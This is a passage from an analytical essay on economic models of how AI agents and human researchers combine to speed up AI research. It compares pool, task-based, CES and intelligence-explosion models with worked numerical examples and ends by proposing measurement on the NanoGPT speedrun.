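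This measure also implies his qualitative conclusion that the agent's share of the progress exceeds its share of the spending whenever the agent is worth using. A dollar of human work is always worth one dollar on this measure, while a dollar of agent work is worth more than one on average, at least up to the switching point.

The size of the difference is another matter, and spending doesn't reveal it. Here is the example again with λ fixed at 0.5 and agents of different speeds:

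| Agent's find rate (r_A) | Spending at the switching point | Human spending replaced | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.277 | 0.470 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.220 | 0.588 | 0.368 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.683 | 0.637 |

The first and third agents get nearly the same amount of money, but the third saves more than six times as much. The fastest agent is the most valuable and gets the least money. Spending on agents falls by four fifths when they become ten times cheaper to use, and an outsider who saw the drop would probably conclude that they had performed poorly.

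### What spending shares can and can't measure

Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input, if a laboratory minimises its costs and research effort has constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles the effort). If running AI models takes 10% of the research budget, then 1% more spending on running them adds 0.1% to research effort. This doesn't conflict with the April draft, because the elasticity describes the effect of the next 1% of spending, while the draft is about the value of all the spending so far.

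The apple-picking model fits badly with constant returns, though. Under constant returns, a laboratory that doubles its budget keeps the same mix of inputs. In the example, the laboratory spends everything above 0.22 units on people, so the agent's share of spending falls from 22% with a budget of 1 to 2.2% with a budget of 10, while the amount of human work the agent replaces stays at 0.59 units.

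A second difficulty is that a better model may not be equivalent to more copies of the old one. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as equivalent when they estimate how much research effort gains from a more capable AI, because they multiply the spending share by an exponent, γ, that converts capability into a quantity of AI labour. In the apple-picking model, however, more spending on the old agent at the switching point saves nothing further, whereas raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the saving from 0.37 units to 0.55. If new models mainly extend reach, the old models' share of spending is a poor guide to how much the new ones will add.

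Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much laboratories spend on running models for research compared with people and experiments. They quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but the statement doesn't include the share itself.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher there was using over $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile over $7,000. These figures imply an average above $900. Assuming a researcher costs a round $2,000 a day, agents would account for 23% of the combined cost at the median and 78% at the 90th percentile. OpenAI's own cost of running the models may well be lower than its prices, and its "researchers" include managers and people who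 build infrastructure.

Willison (2026), a blogger, read the median off OpenAI's chart as close to zero in February and about $150 in June. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The rise would fit an agent with greater reach, since raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example doubles the switching point to 0.44 units. It would fit equally well with researchers giving the same agents more problems to work on.

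The organisation also ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. This does not mean that agents did three quarters of the research. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because research has many bottlenecks, and over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Much of the spending therefore goes to *hybrid effort*, which is work by a human assisted by an agent, while the switching point applies only to agents that search alone.

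## Rival accounts of how machine effort combines with human effort

Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the apple-picking model leaves out hybrid effort. They sort most existing models of AI research into those where apples help the human pick faster and those where apples go towards building more robots, each as tall as a human. Some economists also ask how much human or machine labour can achieve without more chips to run experiments on.

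These models all combine research inputs into a single number, R, which replaces the number of researchers in the Jones function. They differ in the formula for R, and none of them has high and low branches.

### AI that takes over some of the tasks

Research involves many tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code and interpreting results. Suppose machines can do some of them and only people can do the rest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied economic growth this way in 2019. (Charles Jones is the author of the Jones function.) Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the approach to research budgets. Research input is an average of the work done on each task:

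R = [average of r(j)^θ over all tasks j]^(1/θ)

Here r(j) is the amount of task j that people or machines complete, and θ sets the kind of average. At θ = 1 the average is the ordinary one, so extra work on one task fully makes up for missing work on another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which the lowest values count most.

Economists usually describe the same thing with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − θ). It is the percentage by which a buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1, in which case a shortage of one caps output, and substitutes if σ is above 1. The harmonic mean has a σ of 0.5.

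Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines account for a third of research spending, roughly the non-labour share in official statistics. If machines became infinitely good at their present tasks, research would speed up by a factor of 2.25. The laboratory could spend the machines' third of the budget on people instead, who would then do 1.5 times as much on each of their tasks. The abundant machine output would also partly make up for the remaining shortage of human work, which would speed up research by another factor of 1.5.

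In general the ceiling is 1/(q·2/3)², where q is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. Benjamin Jones works through several cases:

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely good | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 1.44 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2.25 |
| These and 25% of today's human tasks | 4 |
| These and 90% of today's human tasks | 225 |

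A tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over about half of today's human tasks, however good they are at the rest.

These figures depend heavily on σ. Benjamin Jones cites earlier estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median θ of about −1. Those estimates come from differences in the people doing the research, so applying them to machines requires a further assumption. He also notes that computers already beat people at arithmetic by many orders of magnitude, yet research has not sped up to match.

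Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a similar model of AI research in particular. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and the laboratory has L people. With unlimited AI labour, research input is at most

L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

With σ = 0.5 and half the tasks open to AI, this is four times what the people could do alone. With Tadepalli's own value of σ, 0.61, it is 5.9 times.

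In practice, the number of chips limits AI labour. If a laboratory has only as much AI labour as human labour, it can at most double its research input, and it reaches that limit once AI can do half of the tasks. Making AI able to do more tasks then adds nothing, since the same chips have to cover more work. Tadepalli therefore treats the range of tasks AI can do and its output per chip as two separate requirements for fast progress.

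He equates the range of tasks with the robot's height in the apple-picking model and criticises Cunningham and Shetty for treating AI labour as abundant. The criticism is fair for the version of their model in which agents improve themselves, where each generation of agents picks everything it can reach. It is less fair for the version with budgets, where r_A is the amount the agent finds per dollar.

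### AI as additional researchers

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from AI that can do all of AI research without people. Shortly after such systems exist, they argue, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use the formula

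R = N^a · E^(1−a)

where N is the amount of AI labour and E is the computing power available for experiments. They hold E constant and let N grow in proportion to the quality of the software, since better software lets the same chips do more thinking. In their median case a is 0.5.

Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The extra speed multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The extra copies add less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden therefore count 30 times as many researchers as 30^0.6, or 7.7, times as many, which multiplies the pace by 7.7^0.5, or 2.8. Together, the two effects make software progress about 15 times as fast.

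Surveys of AI researchers and other methods gave them figures from 5 to 28 for roughly this level of AI. They settled on a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. One reason for caution was that weaker AI systems may have already found the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. This is the central idea of the apple-picking model, but here it only lowers one parameter.

After the initial jump, better software supplies more AI labour, which improves the software again. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*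 (2026) describes the same loop and mentions that limits on computing power and data could slow it.

AI systems don't all have the ability of a human researcher, so a head count needs a conversion from quality to quantity. Cunningham and colleagues write the number of effective AI researchers as

N = K·C^γ

where K is the computing power that runs the AI and C is its capability. For C they use the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and they derive a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 from older research. A rise of ten points on the index then multiplies N by between 4.5 and 20. In other words, a laboratory could get the same amount of research from the old model by running 4.5 to 20 times as much of it.

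Tadepalli objects to this kind of conversion because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The apple-picking model rules this out, because no number of short robots can pick a high apple. Davidson and Houlden make a similar conversion, expressing an improvement in ability as the number of extra copies that would be equally useful, and they call the assumptions behind it speculative.

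### Labour without enough chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat human and AI labour as interchangeable and ask how well the two together can replace computing power for experiments. They use a *CES function*, named for its constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights it is

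R = [½·L^θ + ½·E^θ]^(1/θ)

where L is all research labour, human and AI, and E is again computing power for experiments. Set both to 1 at the start and take σ = 0.5, so that θ = −1. R is then 2·L·E/(L + E). With E fixed at 1, more labour has this effect:

| Labour (L) | Research input (R) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 |

Unlimited machine effort at most doubles research input. Because the formula is symmetric, unlimited chips with the same staff would also at most double it. If that limit seems too low for chips, that is a reason to doubt the low elasticity of substitution (σ).

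The ceiling rises quickly as σ approaches 1. With equal weights it is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30 for θ = −0.2, or σ = 0.83, close to the 32 that equal weights imply. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and the formula becomes the one Davidson and Houlden use, with a = 0.5. They discount their 900-fold increase in AI labour to 231-fold to account for duplicated work. The discounted increase multiplies R by 2 if σ is 0.5, by 15 if it is 1 and by 79 if it is 2.58.

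The last value is one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. They use 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one laboratory in one year. They assume that laboratories keep costs down, so that when computing power gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, computing power per employee rises by σ percent. Regressing one on the other gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, labour can easily replace computing power.

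The second estimate replaces computing power with the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the scale of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates can conflict because chips got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and a laboratory doubles its spending on research computing per employee. Each employee then has 20 times as much computing power. This increase is larger than the tenfold fall in price, so σ is above 1 (about 1.3).

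If the largest models have meanwhile come to need 100 times as much computing power, a frontier experiment costs ten times as much as before, and each employee has a fifth as many. The number of experiments per employee fell by a smaller factor than their price rose, so σ is below 1 (about 0.7). Both calculations use the same laboratory accounts.

The right calculation depends on whether research needs experiments at the scale of the largest models. If researchers can learn what they need from small runs, the first is closer to the truth. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this effect because it assumes that better algorithms make the largest models and the experiments more demanding in the same proportion. A laboratory could avoid this problem by keeping its models the same size, at least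 for a while.

The data can't settle which account is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every laboratory and every year. Their second version therefore assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and training compute appears on both sides of the regression. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

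Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure: final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor everywhere would not distort either estimate of σ, but one that drifted over the decade would.

The first estimate is also less certain than it looks. Whitfill and Wu report that labour and computing power were substitutes in all their checks of this version, but σ fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. A value below 1 indicates complements, though this one is within about one standard error of 1. With only data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill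 and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, and anything from strong complements to strong substitutes remains possible.

### A limit on the rate and a limit on the total

The CES ceiling limits the rate of research, while the ceiling in the apple-picking model limits the total that an agent ever finds. Under the CES ceiling, a laboratory whose research input doubles gets two years' worth of research every year for as long as it keeps going.

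Putting the pool model into the Jones function makes the two comparable. Write b for the exponent that appeared earlier as β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once agents have found everything within their reach, algorithmic efficiency is

A = [r_H·x_H + ln(1/(1 − λ))]^(1/b).

In the earlier example, an agent with a reach of 50% adds at most 7% to ten units of human work, and with b = 1 efficiency also rises by 7%. If b is 0.5, efficiency rises by about 14%, because the exponent is then 2. If b is 0.2, roughly the value estimated from the history of computer chips, the gain is 40%. The limit on added effort is the same in every field, but the resulting efficiency gain depends on how fast the field's ideas run out.

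The share of the work that is beyond the machine plays a similar part in the task model and the apple-picking model, but with very different results:

| Share beyond the machine's ability | Task model with σ = 0.5: largest increase in the rate of research | Apple-picking model: largest addition to total research, in units of r_H·x_H |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 0.69 |
| 10% | 100 times | 2.30 |
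| 1% | 10,000 times | 4.61 |

The difference arises because tasks recur, whereas a discovery, such as a better value for a constant, only has to be made once. Every new idea needs code and a test, so a machine that writes code saves people time on each one. Cunningham and Shetty make the same distinction when they contrast their model with those that have a new set of tasks in each period.

Real AI systems do both sorts of work, so each model may correctly describe a different use of the same system. In that case, the help AI gives people could easily matter more in the long run than what it finds alone. If AI made people 7% more productive, ten further units of human work would yield an extra 0.7 units, as much as the agent with a reach of one half can ever contribute.

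Total improvement can also be limited without a pool. In an extension of their main model, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that training relies on two algorithms whose computing costs add up, and that AI can improve only one of them. If each accounts for half of the cost, eliminating the cost of one would only double overall efficiency. The arithmetic is the same as in the CES example, but it applies to the efficiency already achieved rather than the rate of research. AI progress would then come in what they call a "growth spurt" that ends when the other algorithm dominates the cost. A single algorithm can also have a low ceiling. If code uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its speed.

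### Which data could tell the models apart

Consider a laboratory that has done ten units of human research and adds one unit a year. In one case AI doubles its research input from now on, as in the CES example with unlimited AI labour. In the other, an agent with a reach of 50% quickly finds all it can and then stops. With b = 1, efficiency develops like this:

| Years after the AI's release | Without AI | AI doubles research input | Agent with a reach of 50% |
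|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 11 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 20.7 |

For the first eight months, the one-time jump from the agent looks like the greater acceleration. After ten years, the laboratory with doubled input is 50% ahead of where it would have been without AI, while the laboratory with the agent is 3.5% ahead. A good result in the months after a release is therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

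Waiting longer helps only if the AI stays the same, and developers keep releasing new models. Suppose a new agent comes out each year and halves the share of the pool that is out of reach, raising λ from 50% to 75% to 87.5%. Each release adds 0.69 units. In annual data, research would total 1.69 units a year, exactly as if AI had multiplied human effort by 1.69. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look smooth for this reason, among others. To see the separate jumps, researchers would have to keep using one agent on one problem after its successors had come out.

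They could also test the conversion from quality to quantity. If N = K·C^γ is right, an old AI model with 20 times the computing power should match a new one that scores ten points higher on the Epoch index, even at the high end of the range for γ. If the apple-picking model is right, the old AI model would plateau while the new one kept finding improvements.

To estimate σ, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental computing power, which would be cheaper with AI labour than with human labour. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But with equal weights, doubling labour raises research input by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and managers could hardly guess precisely enough to tell these apart. The gap is much wider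 for a tenfold increase in labour, which raises research input 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.6-fold if it is 2.58.

On the logarithmic graph of the improvements that remain, an agent working alone lowers the line of human progress without changing its slope, while AI that assists people makes the line steeper. To separate these effects, Cunningham and colleagues would like to see data on the returns to spending on agents, on people, and on the two working together.

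### Full automation as a different regime

Defenders of the whole-researcher model can reply that none of this applies to it. Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI can replace every researcher, and an agent that stalls in 2026 is not that kind of AI. Cunningham and Shetty partly concede the point. They call the task models and the whole-researcher models theories of "early" and "late" *recursive self-improvement* (AI improving the AI that comes after it), and they think both fit the present awkwardly, because agents now make discoveries alone but can't replace people.

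In the apple-picking model, as in the defenders' account, the limit disappears if λ reaches 100%, and the agent is then just a faster or cheaper human. A plateau today is evidence about how soon such an agent might exist and how much of the pool will be left for it, but not about what it could do.

The models differ more on the approach to full automation. In one variant of Davidson and Houlden's model, AI gradually speeds up research before full automation. Tadepalli derives a self-reinforcing acceleration even though AI never takes over every task. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, even agents that can reach 99% of the pool add only 46% to what people have achieved after ten units of work.

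## The assumptions about the pool, and what changes without them

The 46% figure depends on several assumptions about the pool. If people find the improvements within the agents' reach twice as fast as they find the others, the figure falls below 0.1%. Relaxing other assumptions raises the agents' contribution, in some cases without limit.

### Whether people take the easy improvements first

Cunningham and Shetty give people a single find rate for the whole pool. Suppose instead that people find the improvements within the agent's reach k times as fast as the rest. Write h for r_H·x_H, the amount of human work so far. The low and high parts of the pool are then

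L = λ·e^(−kh) and H = (1 − λ)·e^(−h).

An agent with an unlimited budget removes all of L, which is this share of what people have left:

L/(L + H) = 1 / (1 + [(1 − λ)/λ]·e^((k−1)h)).

If k is 1, the exponential is 1 and the share is λ, however long people have worked. With k = 2, λ = 0.5 and h = 3, the low part is 0.5·e^(−6), or 0.12% of the original pool, and the high part is 0.5·e^(−3), or 2.49%. The agent can then remove only 4.7% of what is left, compared with 50% if k were 1.

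A small difference between the two rates also matters on problems that people have worked on for a long time. If people find the easy improvements only 20% faster than the hard ones, an agent with a reach of 50% can remove 12% of what remains after ten units of human work.

It isn't obvious that k is above 1, though. People may leave many small improvements unfound because their time is too expensive to spend looking for them. Karpathy's hand-tuned code still had about 20 of these. People in the NanoGPT speedrun have also found easy improvements alongside hard ones. Cunningham and Shetty list Muon, which cut training time by 21% in October 2024, and a new attention mechanism from January 2026, but also a change of one constant from 30 to 15. Such a list can't establish the value of k, because it includes only the improvements people found.

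People can also choose where to look. Cunningham and Shetty say that this may or may not change the implications much, but in a simple case it changes them a lot. Suppose people spread their effort evenly over the tree and then learn that an agent has cleared the lower half. If they move all their effort to the upper half, they search it twice as intensively and find improvements there twice as fast. The agent has then caused a lasting doubling of the rate of human progress, in addition to the one-time gain of 0.69 units. This requires people to know which improvements the agent would have found, which is easier for constants than for new ideas.

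### When a better find makes an old one worthless

In the apple-picking model, the gains are separate and add up, so an easy improvement is worth the same before and after someone finds a hard one.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) instead models research as random draws of production techniques, where only the best technique found so far for each good matters. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), works through the case where the techniques still to be found never change. Each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best, so the nth draw sets a record with probability 1/n. A hundred draws produce about 5.2 records on average, and a thousand produce about 7.5.

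Kortum wanted to explain why the number of American researchers had grown dramatically while the number of patents stayed roughly flat. In the model, research has to grow at a constant rate to maintain a constant flow of records. Even then, productivity grows steadily only if the quality of undiscovered techniques follows a Pareto distribution, in which each record beats the previous one by the same percentage on average. Productivity is then proportional to cumulative research raised to a power. Kortum reports that estimates of this power are generally below 0.1, so doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by at most 7%.

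Jones's equation has the same form when added up over time, and so does the pool model after Cunningham and Shetty's conversion. The three models can therefore give identical results for human progress, yet they give different results for agents.

Suppose an agent can draw only from the lowest share λ of the distribution. It can improve on the human record only if every human draw so far has fallen below its ceiling, which has probability λ^n after n draws. With λ = 0.5, that probability is 0.1% after ten draws. With λ = 0.99, it is 37% after a hundred draws and 0.7% after five hundred. Once the human record has passed the ceiling, the agent adds nothing, however fast it is. By contrast, in the apple-picking model, an agent with a reach of 99% always removes 99% of what people have left.

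The best-draw model suits problems where each solution replaces the last one, such as choosing a single catalyst for a reaction. The apple-picking model suits problems with many parts that can be improved separately, such as a long piece of software. Many problems are in between, with many parts and several competing options for each. Kortum's economy has this structure, since it contains many goods and each new idea applies to a random one.

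Suppose people have tried m options per part on average, again at random. The share of parts in which no human option has passed the agent's ceiling is then e^(−m(1−λ)). With λ = 0.9, this share is 61% when m = 5 and 0.7% when m = 50, so the agent does well where people have tried few options. This version may describe Karpathy's constants better than a fixed reach does, because few people would test fifty values for every constant by hand.

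The ceiling might also move. In the published article, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, the distributions shift if researchers learn from earlier work. A teaching note on the model, *Innovation as a search process*, explains that with a constant number of researchers, improvements become rarer over time if the distribution is fixed, but keep arriving at a constant rate if the worst possible draw rises in step with the best technique in use.

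An agent that edits the best existing code may have this kind of moving ceiling. If it can always find something up to 5% better than its starting point, its own improvements raise the ceiling and it never reaches a plateau. Agents may therefore make no progress beyond the human state of the art, achieve a fixed share of the remaining improvement, or improve without limit, depending on whether their improvements add up and whether the ceiling moves.

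### Local and distant peaks

Improvements can also depend on one another. Cunningham and Shetty regard their model as a simplification of search over a hilly landscape, in which each point is a version of the code and its height is how well that version performs. If the gain from each improvement doesn't depend on the others, a searcher who makes one change at a time and keeps the ones that help will reach the highest point from any starting point.

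Suppose a program with two switches scores 10 with both off, 9 with only the first on, 8 with only the second on, and 14 with both on. A searcher who starts with both off and tries one switch at a time stays at 10, because either change alone lowers the score. Someone who understands why the switches work together turns both on at once and reaches 14. Neither switch has a fixed value, since turning on the first lowers the score by one point when the second is off and raises it by six when the second is on.

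*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) connects such landscapes to the economics of growth. The paper represents each combination of ideas as a string of ones and zeros, and the landscape is more rugged when the value of each element depends on more of the others. A purely local searcher changes one element at a time, so the number of options grows only in proportion to the number of ideas.

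With 20 switches there are 20 single changes but 1,048,576 combinations. At five minutes per test on one chip, as in Karpathy's experiment, testing the single changes takes less than two hours, all 190 pairs 16 hours, all 1,140 triples four days, and all the combinations ten years. A searcher without any insight can therefore escape a local optimum by brute force if that takes only two or three simultaneous changes, but the time needed rises steeply with the number of changes.

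Terence Tao, a mathematician whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, compares AI tools to machines that can jump two metres into the air. The tools get over the lowest walls, but they have been bad at the partial progress that lets people climb higher ones. This is a serious weakness on a rugged landscape, where a step that gains nothing now may be necessary for a larger gain later.

### Discoveries that open up others

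The apple-picking model has a fixed stock of improvements. In the model by Agrawal and colleagues, each discovery adds to the stock, because new ideas are combinations of old ones. A researcher who knows n ideas can form 2^n combinations (counting single ideas and the empty set), so one more idea doubles the number. Most combinations are useless, and people have already found many of the useful ones. The rate of discovery is therefore proportional to

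(Z^c − 1)/c

where Z is the number of combinations and c measures how far extra combinations lead to extra discoveries.

As c approaches zero, the formula becomes ln Z, which is proportional to n. Knowing 100 ideas instead of 50 then doubles the rate of discovery. With c = 0.1, the same increase multiplies the rate by 33. If c stays above zero permanently, growth eventually speeds up without bound, even with a fixed number of researchers. Agrawal and colleagues assume that c falls to zero as knowledge gets more complex. One of their reasons is that unbounded growth would break any reasonable growth model, so they make the assumption partly for convenience.

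The apple-picking model can include a modest version of this effect. Suppose each hard improvement that people find opens up g new easy ones, as Muon created new constants to adjust. If people again find easy and hard improvements at the same rate, the low part becomes

L = e^(−h)·[λ + g·(1 − λ)·h].

The table gives the share of the remaining improvements that an agent can remove, with λ = 0.5 and g = 1:

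| Human work so far (h) | Original model | People find easy improvements twice as fast | Each hard find opens one easy one | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 4.7% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.7% | 86% | 50% |

With both changes, the new easy improvements exactly replace the ones that people take early. The match is exact only for these values, but it weakens one test of the model. If the same agent made the same advance starting from the code of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the original model could be right, or two of its assumptions could be wrong in opposite directions.

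Running the agent again after further human work would distinguish these cases. With both changes to the model, a second run after one more unit of human work removes 39% of what is left, whereas in the original model it removes nothing.

Carnehl and Schneider (2025), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, study a different way in which one discovery helps with later ones. They place research questions on a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers, so solving one question also improves people's guesses about its neighbours. Researchers can expand knowledge by answering a question beyond the known range, or deepen it by filling a gap between two known answers.

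Gans (2025), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, gives formulas for a version without research costs. Let q be the uncertainty (measured as a variance) at which a guess becomes too unreliable to act on. A step of length d beyond the known range, for d up to 4q, is worth

d − d²/(6q).

Longer steps bring more questions within range of a known answer, but they make the guesses in between less precise. The best step has length 3q and is worth 1.5q. Answering the question in the middle of the resulting 3q gap would be worth only 0.75q, so in the model the next researcher does better to step out again, and knowledge grows by repeated steps outward.

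A *moonshot* is a step longer than the one that is best in the short run. A step of 6q is worth only 1.15q at first, but filling the gap afterwards is worth 1.85q. The total is 3q, the same as for two ordinary steps, which produce the same final knowledge. Because the moonshot delivers more of that value later, Gans finds that, without research costs, the best plan is never to step far out and then fill in.

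When research is costly, the order in which questions are answered matters. At a given chance of success, the cost of researching a question is proportional to the uncertainty about its answer, which is 3q for an ordinary step and 1.5q in the middle of a gap of 6q. The middle question costs half as much because the answers on both sides of it are known. Carnehl and Schneider find that moonshots are worthwhile if society is patient and research costs are intermediate.

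If agents are good at filling gaps and people at taking long steps, moonshots become more attractive because they create work that agents can do. But the formulas also imply that a limited agent can keep advancing alone. Suppose an agent can answer only questions with an uncertainty of up to 1.5q. It can still step out by 1.5q, and each step is worth 1.125q, three quarters of the value of the best step. It can then repeat this from its new position, so the limit restricts the length of each step but not the total distance.

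Progress can still stop in this model. Carnehl and Schneider point out that researchers concentrate on the most likely answers and may miss the right one if it is surprising. Otherwise, researchers always want to expand knowledge, because the line of questions has no end. That assumption suits open-ended science better than making one program faster on a given chip, where the hardware sets a minimum time.

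### A gradual edge instead of a plateau

The sharp cutoff at λ, beyond which the agent finds nothing, is also a simplification. Testing pairs and triples of switches suggests that harder improvements take longer to find but that none is strictly out of reach.

Ranking the options before testing them could have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, models an AI that predicts which candidates are most promising, so that researchers test those first. It describes the ranking with a hazard function, which here gives the chance that the next test succeeds if all earlier ones have failed. If the predictions are any good, this chance falls as researchers work down the list.

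With a find rate r that varies across the pool, the remaining share is the average of e^(−rx) over all the improvements. Suppose r falls steadily from 100 for the easiest improvement to 0.01 for the hardest, dropping tenfold across each quarter of the pool. The table compares this agent with the one from the earlier example, which has a reach of 50% and a find rate of 10:

| Units spent on the agent | Remaining with a sharp edge | Remaining with a gradual edge |
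|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 19.8% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 2.4% |

The two agents look the same after 0.1 units. From there, the second agent needs ten times as much money for each further quarter of the pool, until little is left. Its progress slows for a very long time but never stops. A curve like this fits the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises better than a plateau does, since scores there were still rising at the largest budgets.

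The last doubling of the budget, from 0.5 to 1 unit, raises the share of the pool found by 0.3 percentage points with a sharp edge and by 7.5 with a gradual one.

Whether the edge is gradual or sharp would make little difference to a laboratory that can hire people. If people have a find rate of 1 across the whole pool, the expenditure horizon is 0.76 units with the gradual edge and 0.69 with the sharp one, and the switching points are 0.17 and 0.22 respectively.

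### Copies that repeat each other and rivals that race

The apple-picking model also assumes that copies of an agent don't repeat each other's work. Real copies of one AI model are likely to have many of the same ideas, especially if they start from the same code and can't see each other's results.

Suppose ten copies spend 0.02 units each, and 80% of the trials are the same for all of them. They do as much distinct work as 2.8 copies that never repeat each other. With λ = 0.5 and r_A = 10, they find 21% of the pool instead of the 43% they would find without duplication. Agrawal and colleagues, like Davidson and Houlden, account for duplication by raising the number of researchers to a power. In the pool model, duplication lowers the find rate but not the reach, so the copies arrive at the same plateau later. A shared record of failed trials would prevent much of this duplication.

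People and agents may also have the same ideas, although the equation treats their searches as independent. If the agent finds every low apple that the human would have found, the human's search for them adds nothing.

Rival laboratories have a further problem, because each may search for an improvement mainly to find it first. Economists have long studied such races, with models like Glenn Loury's of 1979. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, summarise the general conclusion as excessive entry, meaning that too many searchers join the race. A new entrant counts its whole chance of winning as a gain, even though part of that chance is taken from the other searchers.

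The same agent, with a reach of 50% and a find rate of 10, shows how large the effect can be. Let the whole pool be worth 1, and let only the first finder of an improvement benefit from it. Rivals then divide the value of the finds in proportion to their spending:

| Who runs agents | Total spending | Share of the pool found | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 0.16 | 40.0% | 0.24 |
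| Two rivals | 0.28 | 46.9% | 0.19 |
| Very many rivals | 0.50 | 49.7% | 0 |

A single owner stops spending when the next dollar would yield improvements worth less than a dollar. Very many rivals keep spending until the average dollar yields less than a dollar's worth, and by then they have spent as much as the agents were worth. This calculation ignores the benefit of having the improvements sooner.

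Hopenhayn and Squintani study which problems a fixed number of researchers choose. In their example, one problem is worth 3 and another is worth 1. One researcher alone solves a problem with probability 3/8, while two on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. Over two periods, starting on different problems yields an expected 2.55, and starting together on the valuable one yields 2.50. But each researcher earns more by joining the other on the valuable problem, so both start there.

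The loss here is only 2%. In a larger calculation with many problems, where researchers can't move to a new problem after a discovery, the best allocation is worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. Hopenhayn and Squintani expect larger losses when researchers can move. Researchers also crowd into the easier problems when all problems are equally valuable. Patents don't solve this, because nobody owns a problem before solving it.

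But laboratories may not be in this position. If they keep their improvements secret and care only about their own training costs, an improvement found by one is still there for the others to find, so they waste money repeating each other's searches but don't take anything from each other. If improvements leak quickly, each laboratory would rather wait for the others to pay for the search, and they search too little. Hopenhayn and Squintani set such spillovers aside, but they cite an estimate that innovations are worth twice as much to society as to the innovator. Total research spending could therefore be too low even while too much of it goes to the easy improvements that agents find fastest.

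## Measuring agents against humans in dollars on the NanoGPT speedrun

The worked examples so far use invented values for an agent's reach and find rate. To measure the real values, researchers need a problem that people have worked on in public for a long time, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, which produced the Muon optimizer. They can then start an agent from the best human result and compare its progress with what people would have achieved for the same money.

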